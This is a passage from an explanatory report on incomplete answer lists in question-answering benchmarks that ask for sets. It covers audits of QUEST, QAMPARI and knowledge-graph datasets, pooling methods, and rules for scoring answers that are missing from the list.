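Some of the false negatives weren't real omissions either, because the system was right to leave the page out. Malaviya and colleagues agreed that the missed page belonged on the list in 91.1% of cases for films and books, but in only 81.4% for plants and animals. No worker had checked the plant and animal lists, which probably explains the difference.

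### Why 28.8% is not an error rate for QUEST

The sample contains only cases where the system and the list disagreed. Malaviya and colleagues expect their judgements to match the list much more often for pairs chosen at random. The sample can reveal correct answers that were marked wrong, but not relevant pages that both the list and the system missed.

The share of rejected answers that are correct also depends on the system being tested. Suppose a query has 16 correct answers but the list includes only ten. If a perfect system returns all 16, the scorer rejects the six that aren't listed, and the share is 100%. If a system returns random pages, the scorer rejects almost all of them, and almost none of those are correct, so the share is close to zero even though the list is the same.

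QUEST's best system was much closer to the weak end. Its average precision on the test queries was 16.5%, and its average recall was 36.8%. For a query with ten listed answers, it might typically return 24 pages, including four of the listed answers. If 28.8% of the other 20 pages were relevant, the list would lack about six true answers and be at most 63% complete. The system's real precision would be about 41%, two and a half times the measured figure.

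This calculation is only a rough guide because it applies a rate from the validation queries to averages from the test queries, and the sample mixes errors from two stages of the system. A few queries with very incomplete lists could also account for most of the missing answers. Other judges might have reached a different percentage, since three raters in the film pilot disagreed about more than a third of the pairs.

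### Forty hours of extra searching for QAMPARI

Searching for missing answers without starting from a system's errors measures gaps more directly. Amouyal and colleagues did this for *QAMPARI*, whose lists come from Wikidata and Wikipedia tables. They chose 200 test questions at random, and one author spent 12 minutes on each, looking for additional answers. They call the result the ExtendedSet.

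The search added a mean of 3.13 answers per question, with a median of 2 and a maximum of 16. It added none for 30% of the questions. The test questions have 13.23 listed answers on average, so if the sample was typical, the original lists contained at most 81% of the true answers. The real share is probably lower, because 12 minutes isn't enough to find every answer to a question such as "Who worked for Burton F. C?", which has hundreds.

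At least 70% of these lists were incomplete, so if a benchmark gave credit only for an exact match, a system that returned every true answer and nothing else would have scored at most 30% on them.

Amouyal and colleagues then scored four configurations against both the original and the extended lists. All four used the same keyword search. PIG reads each retrieved passage separately and proposes one answer or none, while FiD reads up to 50 passages together and writes the whole list. They trained each program either on QAMPARI alone or on QAMPARI plus a set of single-answer questions. Each cell gives the score in percent on the original lists, then on the extended ones.

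| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 | Questions with an F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIG, both datasets | 27.9 → 33.1 | 49.3 → 47.1 | 30.7 → 33.2 | 20.5 → 26.0 |
| PIG, QAMPARI only | 28.9 → 33.6 | 45.1 → 42.7 | 30.7 → 32.8 | 23.0 → 29.5 |
| FiD, both datasets | 37.0 → 42.9 | 22.8 → 25.7 | 26.8 → 30.6 | 20.6 → 24.6 |
| FiD, QAMPARI only | 34.6 → 40.6 | 20.5 → 23.3 | 24.3 → 27.8 | 19.6 → 25.1 |

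Precision rose by 4.7 to 6.0 points. This is close to what random gaps in the list would produce, since measured precision would then equal true precision times the share of members on the list. The number of added answers suggests that this share was 81%, and the old precision was 84% to 86% of the new one in each configuration.

Recall rose for FiD and fell for PIG, although the formula predicts no change. FiD must therefore have found a larger share of the added answers than of the original ones, and PIG a smaller share, so the old lists had favoured PIG. For the versions trained on the two datasets, PIG's F1 lead over FiD shrank from 3.9 points to 2.6.

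Amouyal and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same, which is true for precision and recall and almost true for F1, where the longer lists broke a tie between the two versions of PIG. In the last column, though, FiD trained on both datasets fell from second place to last. The three lowest configurations were within about three questions of each other both times, so this change could easily be due to chance.

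The researchers conclude that the original test set is safe to use. The comparison supports this only for systems like the four they tested, which had an F1 of around 30% and made far more real mistakes than they had correct answers marked wrong. If the lists contain 81% of the answers, a perfect system would have an F1 of about 89%, and differences between systems near that level would depend heavily on which answers the lists lack.

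### Sixteen question sets based on knowledge graphs

In the largest re-check of answer keys, Zhang and colleagues examined more than 1,000 questions from 16 older benchmarks that test question answering over knowledge graphs. Two annotators reviewed each question and its listed answer, and discussed any disagreement. The study reported that 57% were correct on average, with 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ, the two most widely used benchmarks.

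"Correct" covers several things here, and they have different consequences for a system that gives a true answer.

| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?" has the answer 1984 | Jordan made his debut in 1984 and returned in 1995 |
| Outdated answer | "Who is the president of Peru now?" has the answer Ollanta Humala | Humala left office in 2016 |
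| Incomplete answer | A question about the animals that support the British coat of arms has the answer "lion" | The unicorn is missing |
| Poor question | "What does George Wilson do for a living?" | Several people and fictional characters have that name |

Only the coat of arms example has an incomplete answer list. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many faults of each kind they found, so the 57% can't be turned into a rate of missing members. Many of the answers are outdated because WebQSP and CWQ rely on Freebase, a knowledge graph that nobody has maintained since 2016.

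Only some of the incomplete lists in these examples could be completed in practice. The list for the coat of arms needs only the unicorn. But another question asks for a fossil specimen from the Eocene, which lasted more than 20 million years, and the only listed answer is *Darwinius masillae*. No one could list every such specimen, and the question's author probably had one fossil in mind, so narrowing the question would be the better repair.

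A list can also be too long. "What was the book written by Charles Darwin?" is worded as if there were one book, but it has 153 listed answers, 94 of them distinct. If a scorer counted every entry, a system would have to repeat titles to get full marks.

Zhang and colleagues checked small samples, with 300 questions from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the other datasets. With 60 questions, a result of 45% has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. The published figures also have some inconsistencies. The rates in the table average about 56%, not 57%, and MetaQA's correctness rate is 20% in the table but 25% in the text. FreeBaseQA's 98.67% isn't a possible result for 60 questions. "A little over half" is a safer summary than 57%, and because the rates range from 20% to almost 99%, the average is a poor estimate for any one dataset.

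In the same researchers' error analysis of their own KGQAGen benchmark, at least three of the 11 faulty questions have three or more listed answers. Only about 29 questions in the sample would have lists that long, so accuracy on those questions was probably at most about 90%, compared with 96% for the whole sample.

One of the three questions is which owner of the Shroud of Turin was a dynastic house rather than a person. The list contains the House of Savoy, two individuals and "pope". The audit's comment on this question is partly wrong, because it describes the House of Savoy, a dynasty and the only correct answer on the list, as an individual. Re-checking also relies on human judgement, so a second audit would probably change some of the verdicts.

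In describing their method, Zhang and colleagues write that the program accepted a question only if the query returned exactly the model's answers, but in their error analysis they write that any overlap was enough. Under that looser rule, one of these lists could pass even if it lacked answers that the query had returned. They give one example of an incomplete list, for a question that many mathematicians fit but that has only Dirichlet as its answer.

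### Facts that Wikidata doesn't confirm

Some researchers use Wikidata to check a language model's statements without requiring it to match a fixed benchmark list. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) tests a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions to check the draft, and then revises it. One test has 56 questions of the form "Who are some [Profession]s who were born in [City]?" Each typically has about 600 answers in Wikidata, and the model is scored on precision against that list.

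The description of this test includes no correction for gaps in Wikidata. If a person's birthplace or occupation is missing there, naming that person counts as an error, even if the model is right. Precision suits a question that asks for "some" people, because nobody expects all 600, but gaps in the list lower precision more directly than any other measure.

Gaps can also make the revision step look better than it is. Suppose a model names 20 people who all fit, and Wikidata lacks five of them. The measured precision is 75%. If the model then drops those five because it can't confirm them, precision rises to 100%, although the revised answer is worse. The revision step surely removes many false names too, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

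How often this happens depends on the type of fact. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) used language models to write the facts for expert systems, programs that answer questions by applying logical rules to stored facts. In a small check, a program then looked in Wikidata for 76 facts from GPT-4.1 about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War.

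Wikidata confirmed 36 of the 76 facts, or 47%. It confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years but none of nine claims that one person had influenced another. Garrido-Merchán and Puente attribute the nine failures to Wikidata's incomplete coverage of influence, which is plausible because Marx has one birth year but no source could list everyone who influenced him. Even so, Amouyal and colleagues included "influenced by" among the 135 relations they used to build QAMPARI's questions. Nine claims are far too few to estimate a rate, and the published breakdown by relation adds up to 67 facts, not 76.

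The study is more useful for separating gaps from naming errors. Of the 40 facts that Wikidata didn't confirm, 26 seemed to contradict it. The researchers inspected these and found that 24 were naming errors, in which the program had matched a name to the wrong entry. For example, a search for "Hamlet" had returned the 1948 film, so the program couldn't confirm that Shakespeare wrote the play. Another 13 facts were missing from Wikidata, so gaps caused at most 13 of the 40 failures. The program couldn't check the remaining fact.

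### Unsupported statements that may be true

A scorer can use a third label to avoid marking facts false just because they are missing from its reference sources. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked 20 language models to state everything they knew about subjects chosen at random from Wikipedia. Its benchmark, BeQu, compares each statement with passages from the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. A judge model decides whether the passages support the statement, contradict it or do neither.

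Across all 20 models, the passages contradicted 7.0% of the sampled statements and neither supported nor contradicted 43.8%. BeQu's precision counts only supported statements as correct, so about 86% of the statements it does not count as correct are unconfirmed rather than contradicted. Some of these unconfirmed statements are certainly true. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, while the passages placed it in Kolkata. The two locations agree because Rajarhat is part of Kolkata.

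The reference pages are also incomplete. Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 200 web pages, instead of 20, for each of 100 subjects. On average, the first 20 pages contained 41% of the information in the full set. A true statement can therefore lack support because the evidence is on a page the benchmark didn't collect or in a passage its search didn't retrieve.

Counting the unconfirmed statements as true would be just as wrong. The researchers also asked about 100 subjects they had invented, such as a public transport system of flying vehicles in Milan, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 statements about 43 of them. The judge model makes mistakes too, and its ratings matched human ratings in 83% of the cases checked.

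Precision scores can depend more on how a benchmark treats unconfirmed statements than on the errors it can prove. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 64.8% and GPT-OSS-120B had 21.7%, but the passages contradicted similar shares of their statements, 7.2% and 8.0%. Most of the difference in precision comes from statements that the passages neither confirmed nor contradicted. Many of GPT-OSS-120B's may be made up, or more of them may be true but missing from the pages. Giordano and Razniewski consider the ranking robust because every model is checked against the same pages, but a model that gives more true facts missing from those pages would still be marked down for them.

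Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, also ask whether an answer key can tell a model's mistakes from true facts that the annotators left out. They study facts that language models extract from documents, and their key comes from Re-DocRED, a relabelled version of an older dataset.

Names complicate this test too. Between 10% and 19% of the extracted facts mention something that Lin and colleagues couldn't match to an entry in the key, and the ranking of two models depends on how these facts are counted. Without them, Claude Sonnet 5 has a precision of 52.8% and a version of Qwen that reasons before it answers has 51.0%. Claude also leads if all the unmatched facts count as wrong, but Qwen leads by 60.3% to 58.8% if they all count as right.

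### Errors caused by names and formatting

Strict text matching can mark correct answers wrong even when the answer key is perfect. In WebQSP, the listed answer to a question about Australia's currency is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on their own benchmark by asking GPT-4o-mini whether answers that didn't match the key exactly had the same meaning. Counting those that did as correct raised GPT-4.1's F1 from 48.0% to 57.7%. This second check can only raise the score, so part of the increase may come from answers that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted.

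*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect in a test of three commercial search services. Of the 300 final answers, 65 matched the key exactly. One of the researchers reviewed the rest without knowing which service had supplied the evidence, and accepted 11 more. Exact matching had therefore rejected 11 of the 76 correct answers, or 14%. The reviewer still rejected rounded numbers and answers that included too much, and treated "Punjabi" and "Western Punjabi" as different answers, so a more lenient reviewer would have accepted more.

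Scoring errors caused by formatting are easier to fix than those caused by naming. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two judge models relabelled 1,770 answers that a strict program had scored, and agreed with it on 96.6% and 95.9% of them. Most disagreements occurred because the program couldn't read the response, for example when an agent had put its answer line in bold. On the 1,515 responses that the program could read, each judge agreed with it in 98.2% of cases. Most of the remaining disagreements were over correct answers written in another form or with extra words.

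These checks compare a response with the listed answer, so they can't reveal a gap in the list. A judge model that accepts "AUD" for "Australian dollar" will still reject a cathedral that the gold set lacks. A naming error can also be mistaken for a gap in the list. If an agent returns a listed cathedral under its Spanish name and the scorer fails to match it, the scorer records both a wrong answer and an omission. If the cathedral is missing from the gold set, the scorer records only a wrong answer. An unmatched extra answer alongside an unmatched listed one is therefore a sign of a naming error, although two separate mistakes can produce the same pattern.

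### Few audits of agents' unlisted answers

When web-searching agents answer questions that call for a list, some of their answers are missing from the reference list. Researching each of these answers and recording why the list lacks it would give the most useful evidence for current benchmarks, but hardly anyone seems to have published such an audit in 2025 or 2026. The recent checks of search agents that distinguish differences in wording from real mistakes mostly cover questions with a single answer.

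The closest work is a review of 100 QUEST questions by Scales and colleagues. While studying errors, they noticed that some answers the scorer had rejected were correct but missing from the answer lists, so they rechecked the lists. The systems they tested read supplied pages and didn't search the web. Their version of the test covered only 328 of QUEST's subjects, so the review could find a missing answer only if it was among those 328.

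That smaller collection also introduced another reason for disagreement, because it contained only the passages that QUEST's workers had marked as evidence. Scales and colleagues found that this sometimes removed text relevant to a question. A film could therefore be a true answer even though the passage that proved it was missing, and a system could reasonably leave the film out.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues audited their gold sets before testing agents. Their rules require evidence that each plausible candidate either meets the conditions or fails a specific one. Failing to find evidence doesn't count either way. If no document gives the full list or its size, and there is no fixed group of candidates to check one by one, a set can pass after a recorded search finds no further members. They acknowledge that such a search doesn't prove there are none.

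The older rates can't be applied directly to today's agents. QUEST's 28.8% comes from a system that was wrong most of the time. If the lists are equally incomplete, an agent that makes few real mistakes should have a larger share of correct answers among those marked wrong. But *DeepSearchQA*'s gold sets, for which three people researched each answer independently, are probably more complete than lists copied from categories, which would reduce the number of correct answers marked wrong. Without an audit, it isn't clear how many of the extra items in an agent's answer are guesses and how many are correct items that the reviewers missed.

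## Methods for finding missing members and limiting their effect

Researchers who test search engines faced incomplete answer lists long before agents existed, because nobody can read every document in a large collection to decide which are relevant to a query. They responded with pooling, in which they merge the results of several systems and judge the merged list. Makers of set questions now use pooling too, along with second searches, stricter rules for accepting a list, and more cautious scoring of unlisted answers.

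### Pooling, step by step

*Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) credits the idea to Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen. The organisers of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, were the first to put it into practice, according to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022). For a set question, it works like this:

1. Several systems answer the same question.
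2. The organisers take the top results from each system, or the whole answer if it isn't ranked.
3. They merge these results and remove duplicates.
4. A person or a model judges every item in the merged list.
5. The items judged correct become the gold set, and anything outside the pool counts as wrong.

Judging the top results of search systems is far more useful than judging a random sample of the collection, because search systems are designed to rank relevant documents first. Relevant documents are usually so rare that a random sample small enough to judge would be expected to contain none.

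A pool contains more of the missing members if it takes many results from each system and the systems differ. Both cost money, and *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) describes the trade-off between the number of systems and the number of results from each. It adds that a good pool should also allow a fair ranking of systems that didn't contribute to it.

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, describe a pool that grows as new systems arrive. If Rᵢ is the set of documents that system i returns for a query, the pool for N systems is:

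P = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R_N

For each new system, a language model judges only the returned documents that are not already in the pool of earlier systems' results. In tests of 11 systems, pooling reduced the number of judgements by about two-thirds because the systems returned many of the same documents.

A growing pool changes old scores. A system's precision stays the same, because the pool already contained everything it returned. When other systems find new members, every system's recall on that question falls by the same factor, so the ranking by recall doesn't change. The ranking by F1 can change. Suppose one system returns eight items, all correct, and another returns 14, ten of them correct. If the gold set has ten members, their F1 scores are 0.89 and 0.83. If other systems' answers extend it to 30 members, the scores become 0.42 and 0.45, and the second system ranks first.

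### What a pool misses and which systems it favours

Pooling the answers of several systems can't reveal a member that none of them returned. Suppose a gold set lacks ten members and each of three agents finds half of them. If the agents search independently, together they should find about nine of the ten. If they all read the same pages, they find the same five, and the other five remain undetected.

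A pool also favours the systems that contributed to it. If a new agent finds a member that none of them found, the scorer counts it as wrong. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) calls this bias a well-known problem when researchers reuse a pool to test new systems.

Nelson and colleagues measured the bias by removing one family of systems at a time from the pool and treating documents found only by that family as irrelevant. Pairs of systems swapped ranks ten times on TREC-COVID, a collection about the pandemic, eight times on a collection of financial questions, once on a third collection and never on a fourth. The two most affected collections also had the most relevant documents per query, according to the earlier human judgements. This suggests that questions with long answer lists are more exposed to the bias, though four collections are too few to be sure.

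Judging the missing documents reversed all 19 changes, as expected, because this restored the full pool. The reversal doesn't show that the full pool was complete.

The *CMASS* search tests illustrate how much a pool can depend on one contributor. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues pooled documents from three agents to find more evidence for their answers. This added 3,456 supporting documents, counting a document once for each question it supports, and 2,956 of them (86%) came from only one agent each. Without the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, the pool would have lacked 1,353. The researchers warn that their pool favours these three agents over later ones. A pool of set members, rather than documents, should depend less on any one agent, because a member usually appears in several documents.

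### Table-as-Search's merged answers

In *Table-as-Search*, Lan, Henry and colleagues (2026) used pooling for questions that have no existing list of answers to copy. The paper is mainly about an agent that tracks its search in a table, but the researchers also wrote 20 test questions based on work in online retail. One asks for 30 merchants that sell Adidas sneakers in Spain, offer competitive prices and have mature experience selling to consumers. The researchers considered it infeasible to list every such merchant.

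In one approach, researchers merged the verified answers from commercial systems, such as Exa and Gemini Deep Research, with those from their own agents and human experts. The experts checked the merged list and kept a second list of names that had turned out to be wrong. A scorer can then match answers against both lists, so experts need to check only new names.

The table-based agent had an F1 of 55.9% for finding the right merchants, compared with 51.2% for Gemini Deep Research and 39.3% for a team of agents without the table. All three had contributed answers to the stored list, so the bias against systems that didn't contribute doesn't explain the differences. That bias would affect a later system if somebody scored it against the list without checking its new names.

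Asking for a fixed number also changes what the score means. In one published example, the question asks for 20 American lighting merchants and the agent's F1 is 95.0%. Nineteen correct answers would give that score if precision and recall were both calculated out of 20. Under that rule, an agent could score 100% without finding every merchant. Gaps in the merged list would matter less, but the question would no longer test whether an agent can find the whole set.

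### A second list in Ko-WideSearch

*Ko-WideSearch* avoids open-ended sets like these. An agent builds each table from a set with official bounds and an authoritative full list, aiming for 8 to 40 members. For example, one set contains the heads elected in South Korea's 17 provinces and major cities in two local elections, which gives 34 rows. If a set has at least 100 members, the program divides it into ranges, lists each range and merges the results. Facts that can change have a stated date, such as June 2026.

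A second agent, which runs on a model from a different family, then lists the members from the question alone. The program treats one list as the answer and the other as the gold set, and accepts the table only if the F1 score is at least 0.7. This tests the question's wording as well as the list, since an ambiguous question would probably produce two different lists.

The threshold is low. The median table in the easiest group has 14 rows. If the second agent found all 14 members and 12 more, the F1 would be 28/40, or 0.7, and the table would still pass with only 14 of those 26 members. Most pairs of lists probably agreed much better, but the paper doesn't report how well.

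Another check looks up each attribute again, such as an airline's fleet size, and drops any column where agreement between the two sets of values is below 0.6. At least one column must remain. The check makes the cells more reliable but can't reveal a missing row, because it covers only members already on the list.

Finally, a native speaker checked a sample from each difficulty level for missing members, unclear boundaries and wrong values. The benchmark's author reports no error rate from this review, and says that a program checked the dataset and that there was no formal study of agreement between reviewers.

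On a subset of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 identified set members with a precision of 85% and a recall of 86%. These scores offer some reassurance that the gold sets aren't missing many members that the agent could find. Random gaps in the gold sets would lower precision but not recall, so large gaps of this kind would probably have made the agent's precision clearly lower than its recall. This comparison can't detect missing members that the agent also failed to find.

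### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Two agents often agree because they read the same page. If a web page lists only eight of Korea's nine low-cost airlines, two agents that copy it will agree, and the gold set will lack the ninth. Adding more agents wouldn't help if they all relied on that page.

Using different model families protects against some model errors, such as relying on a false memory or stopping too early. But it doesn't give the agents different sources, so their lists may not be independent enough for a capture-recapture estimate.

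As with *DeepSearchQA*'s reviewers, agreement mainly shows that both agents read the source correctly. That is enough when the source defines the set, as an electoral commission's results page defines the set of election winners.

For other sets, a second search is more informative if it uses a different method from the first. To list cathedrals, one person could start from published lists while another goes through the dioceses one by one. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did something similar for changed answers and for questions that ask for a total, using one agent to look for documents that contain lists and another to search for candidates by name.

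### Three ways for a list to pass in CMASS

In *CMASS*, every member of an answer set needs evidence from the fixed document collection, and the whole set can pass in one of three ways.

The first is a document that gives the full list or its size. Because the auditors also verify each member, a matching total is stronger evidence than it would be alone. If a reliable page gives the total as 12 under the same criterion and the list has 12 verified members, none is missing.

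A set also passes if it comes from a fixed group and the auditors have checked every member. For a question about petrol prices from 2020 to 2022, for example, they can check all 36 months.

When neither method is possible, the researchers accept a recorded search that finds no further members. An agent searches for lists, known candidates and descriptions of the category, and inspects the first 50 results of each query. A separate agent then tries to find a missing or wrongly included member, and another checks its evidence. One unresolved plausible candidate is enough to block the list.

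One of the researchers reviews each question that passes. If the agents find a proven error, the question gets one more repair attempt and is removed if they find a second.

The final version has 71 questions from DeepSearchQA, 39 of which have more than one answer. The researchers left 31 unchanged, reworded nine, removed a condition from 13, narrowed 12 and changed the answers to six. They also adapted 68 questions from Total Recall QA, a benchmark of questions about totals and other calculations over sets, and changed the answers to 16 of them. The table shows two examples from each benchmark.

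| Question | What the audit found | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players drafted by NBA teams from 2015 to 2024, born in the first week of August, who exceeded 15 points a game "in a season" | Sasha Vezenkov qualified through a EuroLeague season but wasn't on the list | Specified an NBA season, which kept the three listed players |
| Months from 2020 to 2023 that met a condition on petrol prices | The price table in the collection ended in April 2023 | Shortened the period to 2020–2022 |
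| Number of Louisa May Alcott's siblings, apart from her sister Anna | The source had two sisters but not a brother who lived for two days | Changed "siblings" to "sisters" |
| Number of US states that met two geographical conditions | The answer of eight wrongly included Kentucky | Changed the answer to seven |

In three of these cases, the researchers changed the question to fit the list. This is sensible when the original wording was broader than its author intended, and it is often less work than completing the list. But it changes the task, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

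The six changed answers aren't an error rate for *DeepSearchQA*, because some answers had to change after the researchers changed the question, and a question with a correct original list could still drop out if the collection lacked evidence. The paper doesn't report how many sets passed under each of the three rules, which would help readers judge how complete the lists are.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a search missed nothing, because that would require checking all 553 million documents. Their agents all search with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, so they may all miss a document that describes a member in unusual words.

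### Invented facts in LIMIT+

Degenhart and colleagues avoided missing members by inventing the facts. Their test, *LIMIT+*, contains 50,000 invented people, each with a list of likes. A program records who likes each of 1,848 things and combines these groups to answer 700 queries. For "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?", it takes everyone who likes the biscuits and removes those who like the team. A person likes only what is on their list, so the closed-world assumption is true by definition and the gold set is exact.

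Every item marked wrong is therefore a real mistake, unless the program has a bug. Researchers could also delete members from the gold sets and measure how the scores change, as Yang and colleagues did with their generated family tree.

But a list of likes is much simpler than a web page. BM25 found 20% of the listed answers on *QUEST* in its first 100 results, and 84% on *LIMIT+*, where the queries and descriptions use the same words. An agent tested on *LIMIT+* never has to compare conflicting sources, interpret a vague criterion or decide whether an old page is still correct. Degenhart and colleagues recommend *LIMIT+* for diagnosing particular weaknesses, not as a benchmark on its own.

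### Lists compiled by people in MoNaCo

Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) kept real facts and paid people to find the answers for their benchmark, *MoNaCo*. It has 1,315 questions that a historian or an amateur cook might ask. One is whether women in Europe are more likely to lead left-wing parties than right-wing ones, and its evidence comes from 719 Wikipedia pages.

Nobody could be expected to answer such a question in one sitting, so the researchers divided the questions into about 90,000 smaller ones, 8,549 of which ask for a list. Two workers answered each list question. Their lists counted as agreeing if the number of shared items was more than 77% of the longer list's length and the difference in length was less than 25% of it. If the lists didn't agree, more workers answered the question, one at a time, until two lists did.

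This is much stricter than the threshold in *Ko-WideSearch*. Lists of 14 and 26 items that share 14 would score only 0.54 on the first test. But the gold set keeps only the items that both workers found, so it can be less complete than either worker's list. Suppose a question has ten true answers, and one worker finds all ten while the other finds eight. The lists pass, with an overlap of 0.80 and a length difference of 0.20, and the gold set loses the two answers that only the first worker found.

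Keeping only the items that two workers both found protects against one worker's mistakes but makes the list less complete. If each worker independently found 90% of the members, their shared list would have 81% of them and their merged list 99%. The merged list would contain more errors, so somebody would have to check each item that only one worker had found, as in pooling.

A gap in one of these smaller lists may not affect the final answer. Omitting one party leader from a list of hundreds would seldom change which side has the larger share of women. The gap matters more if the final answer is a list, or if two totals are close.

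MoNaCo's questions are much closer to real research than those in *LIMIT+*, but its answers come only from English Wikipedia, so an agent that searches the whole web may find true members that Wikipedia lacks. The method also takes a lot of human work. The researchers reviewed the final answer to every question themselves and still can't guarantee that the lists are complete, whereas a program can guarantee this for invented people.

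### Scoring an answer that isn't on the list

No method of building a gold set for real-world questions removes every gap, so the scorer still needs a rule for unlisted answers. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes three options for unjudged documents: count them as irrelevant, remove them from the results, or report a range of possible scores. It finds drawbacks in all three. Another option is to judge the documents.

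Suppose a question asks for all the Catholic cathedrals in a small country, and the gold set has eight. An agent returns ten names, seven of which are in the gold set. Of the other three, one is a new cathedral confirmed by a published decree, one is a basilica that has never been a cathedral, and one is a church whose status the judge can't establish.

| Treatment of the three unlisted names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
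|---|---|---|---|
| Count all as wrong | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Judge them on evidence and count the unresolved one as wrong | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Leave all unscored | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Report a range from all wrong to all right | 0.70–1.00 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.78–0.95 |

Judging the names gives the agent credit for the new cathedral and still penalises it for the basilica. The new cathedral also becomes the ninth member of the gold set, so the scorer has to recalculate every earlier result. If an agent had returned exactly the original eight, its F1 would fall from 1.00 to 0.94.

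Judging costs more than the other options, and judges make mistakes. When Nelson and colleagues gave the same documents to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two models agreed on the relevance of 84% to 92% of them. Their judgments still produced similar rankings of the search systems on TREC-COVID, with a correlation of 0.89 on the main measure. Errors can partly cancel out in a ranking, but each false acceptance puts a wrong member in the gold set. A judge of set members therefore needs the exact criterion and a source for each decision.

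Leaving unlisted names unscored takes little work and avoids marking correct answers wrong, but it removes the penalty for guessing. The agent could add a hundred random churches and still have a precision of 1.00. This rule is suitable only if the benchmark limits the number of answers or penalises guesses in some other way.

The range shows how much of the score depends on unlisted names. It can be too wide to rank two agents, but judging the unlisted names narrows it. Once the judge accepts the new cathedral and rejects the basilica, only one church is unresolved, and the F1 lies between 0.84 and 0.90.

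Even the full range doesn't account for members missing from both lists. If the unresolved church isn't a cathedral and both lists omit two other cathedrals, the agent's true F1 is 0.76, below the lowest value in the table. Finding such omissions requires more research into the set itself.

For most benchmarks, the best compromise is probably to judge unlisted names, keep lists of those accepted, rejected and unresolved, and report a range for what remains. The lists reduce the work in each new test, because judges need to examine only names that no earlier agent returned. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* also mentions attempts to correct for the bias in a pool by judging a small set of queries exhaustively. For set questions, this would mean thoroughly researching a random sample and using the result to estimate the gaps in the other answer sets.

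### What to publish with an answer list

Readers can't interpret a score without knowing where the gold set came from, what date it describes, what counts as a member and how complete it is likely to be. Recent benchmarks publish some of this information. Each *Ko-WideSearch* record has fields for the sources, any exclusions and the date of facts that can change, but gives only one source address for a whole table.

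Wolfson and colleagues publish the date of every answer and label each question by how soon its answer is likely to change. They expect 49.8% of the answers to stay the same, 34.1% to change every few years and 16.1% to change every year. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues keep a dated history of *CMASS*, which grew from 57 questions in August 2026 to 423 in October, and ask researchers to state which version they used.

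None of the three estimates how complete its lists are. A useful record could look like this one, for an invented country with 48 dioceses, each with one cathedral.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | A named Catholic directory, with a saved copy of the page |
| Date | Cathedrals in use on 1 October 2026, copied on 3 October |
| Criterion | The seat of a Catholic diocese of any rite, excluding co-cathedrals and former cathedrals |
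| Check | A second person visited each diocese's website without seeing the list |
| Estimated completeness | 47 of 48 cathedrals confirmed and listed (98%), with one diocese unresolved |
| Changes | Version 1.1 added a cathedral that an agent had found, and all earlier answers were rescored |

An estimate of completeness should be reported with its method, because 98% from a check of every diocese is much stronger evidence than 98% agreement between two agents that read the same directory. Benchmark makers can't check thousands of lists this thoroughly, but they can research a random sample and publish how many members they added, as Amouyal and colleagues did for 200 *QAMPARI* questions. Separate estimates for different kinds of question would be more useful than one average, since a list of election winners is likely to be far more complete than a list of merchants.
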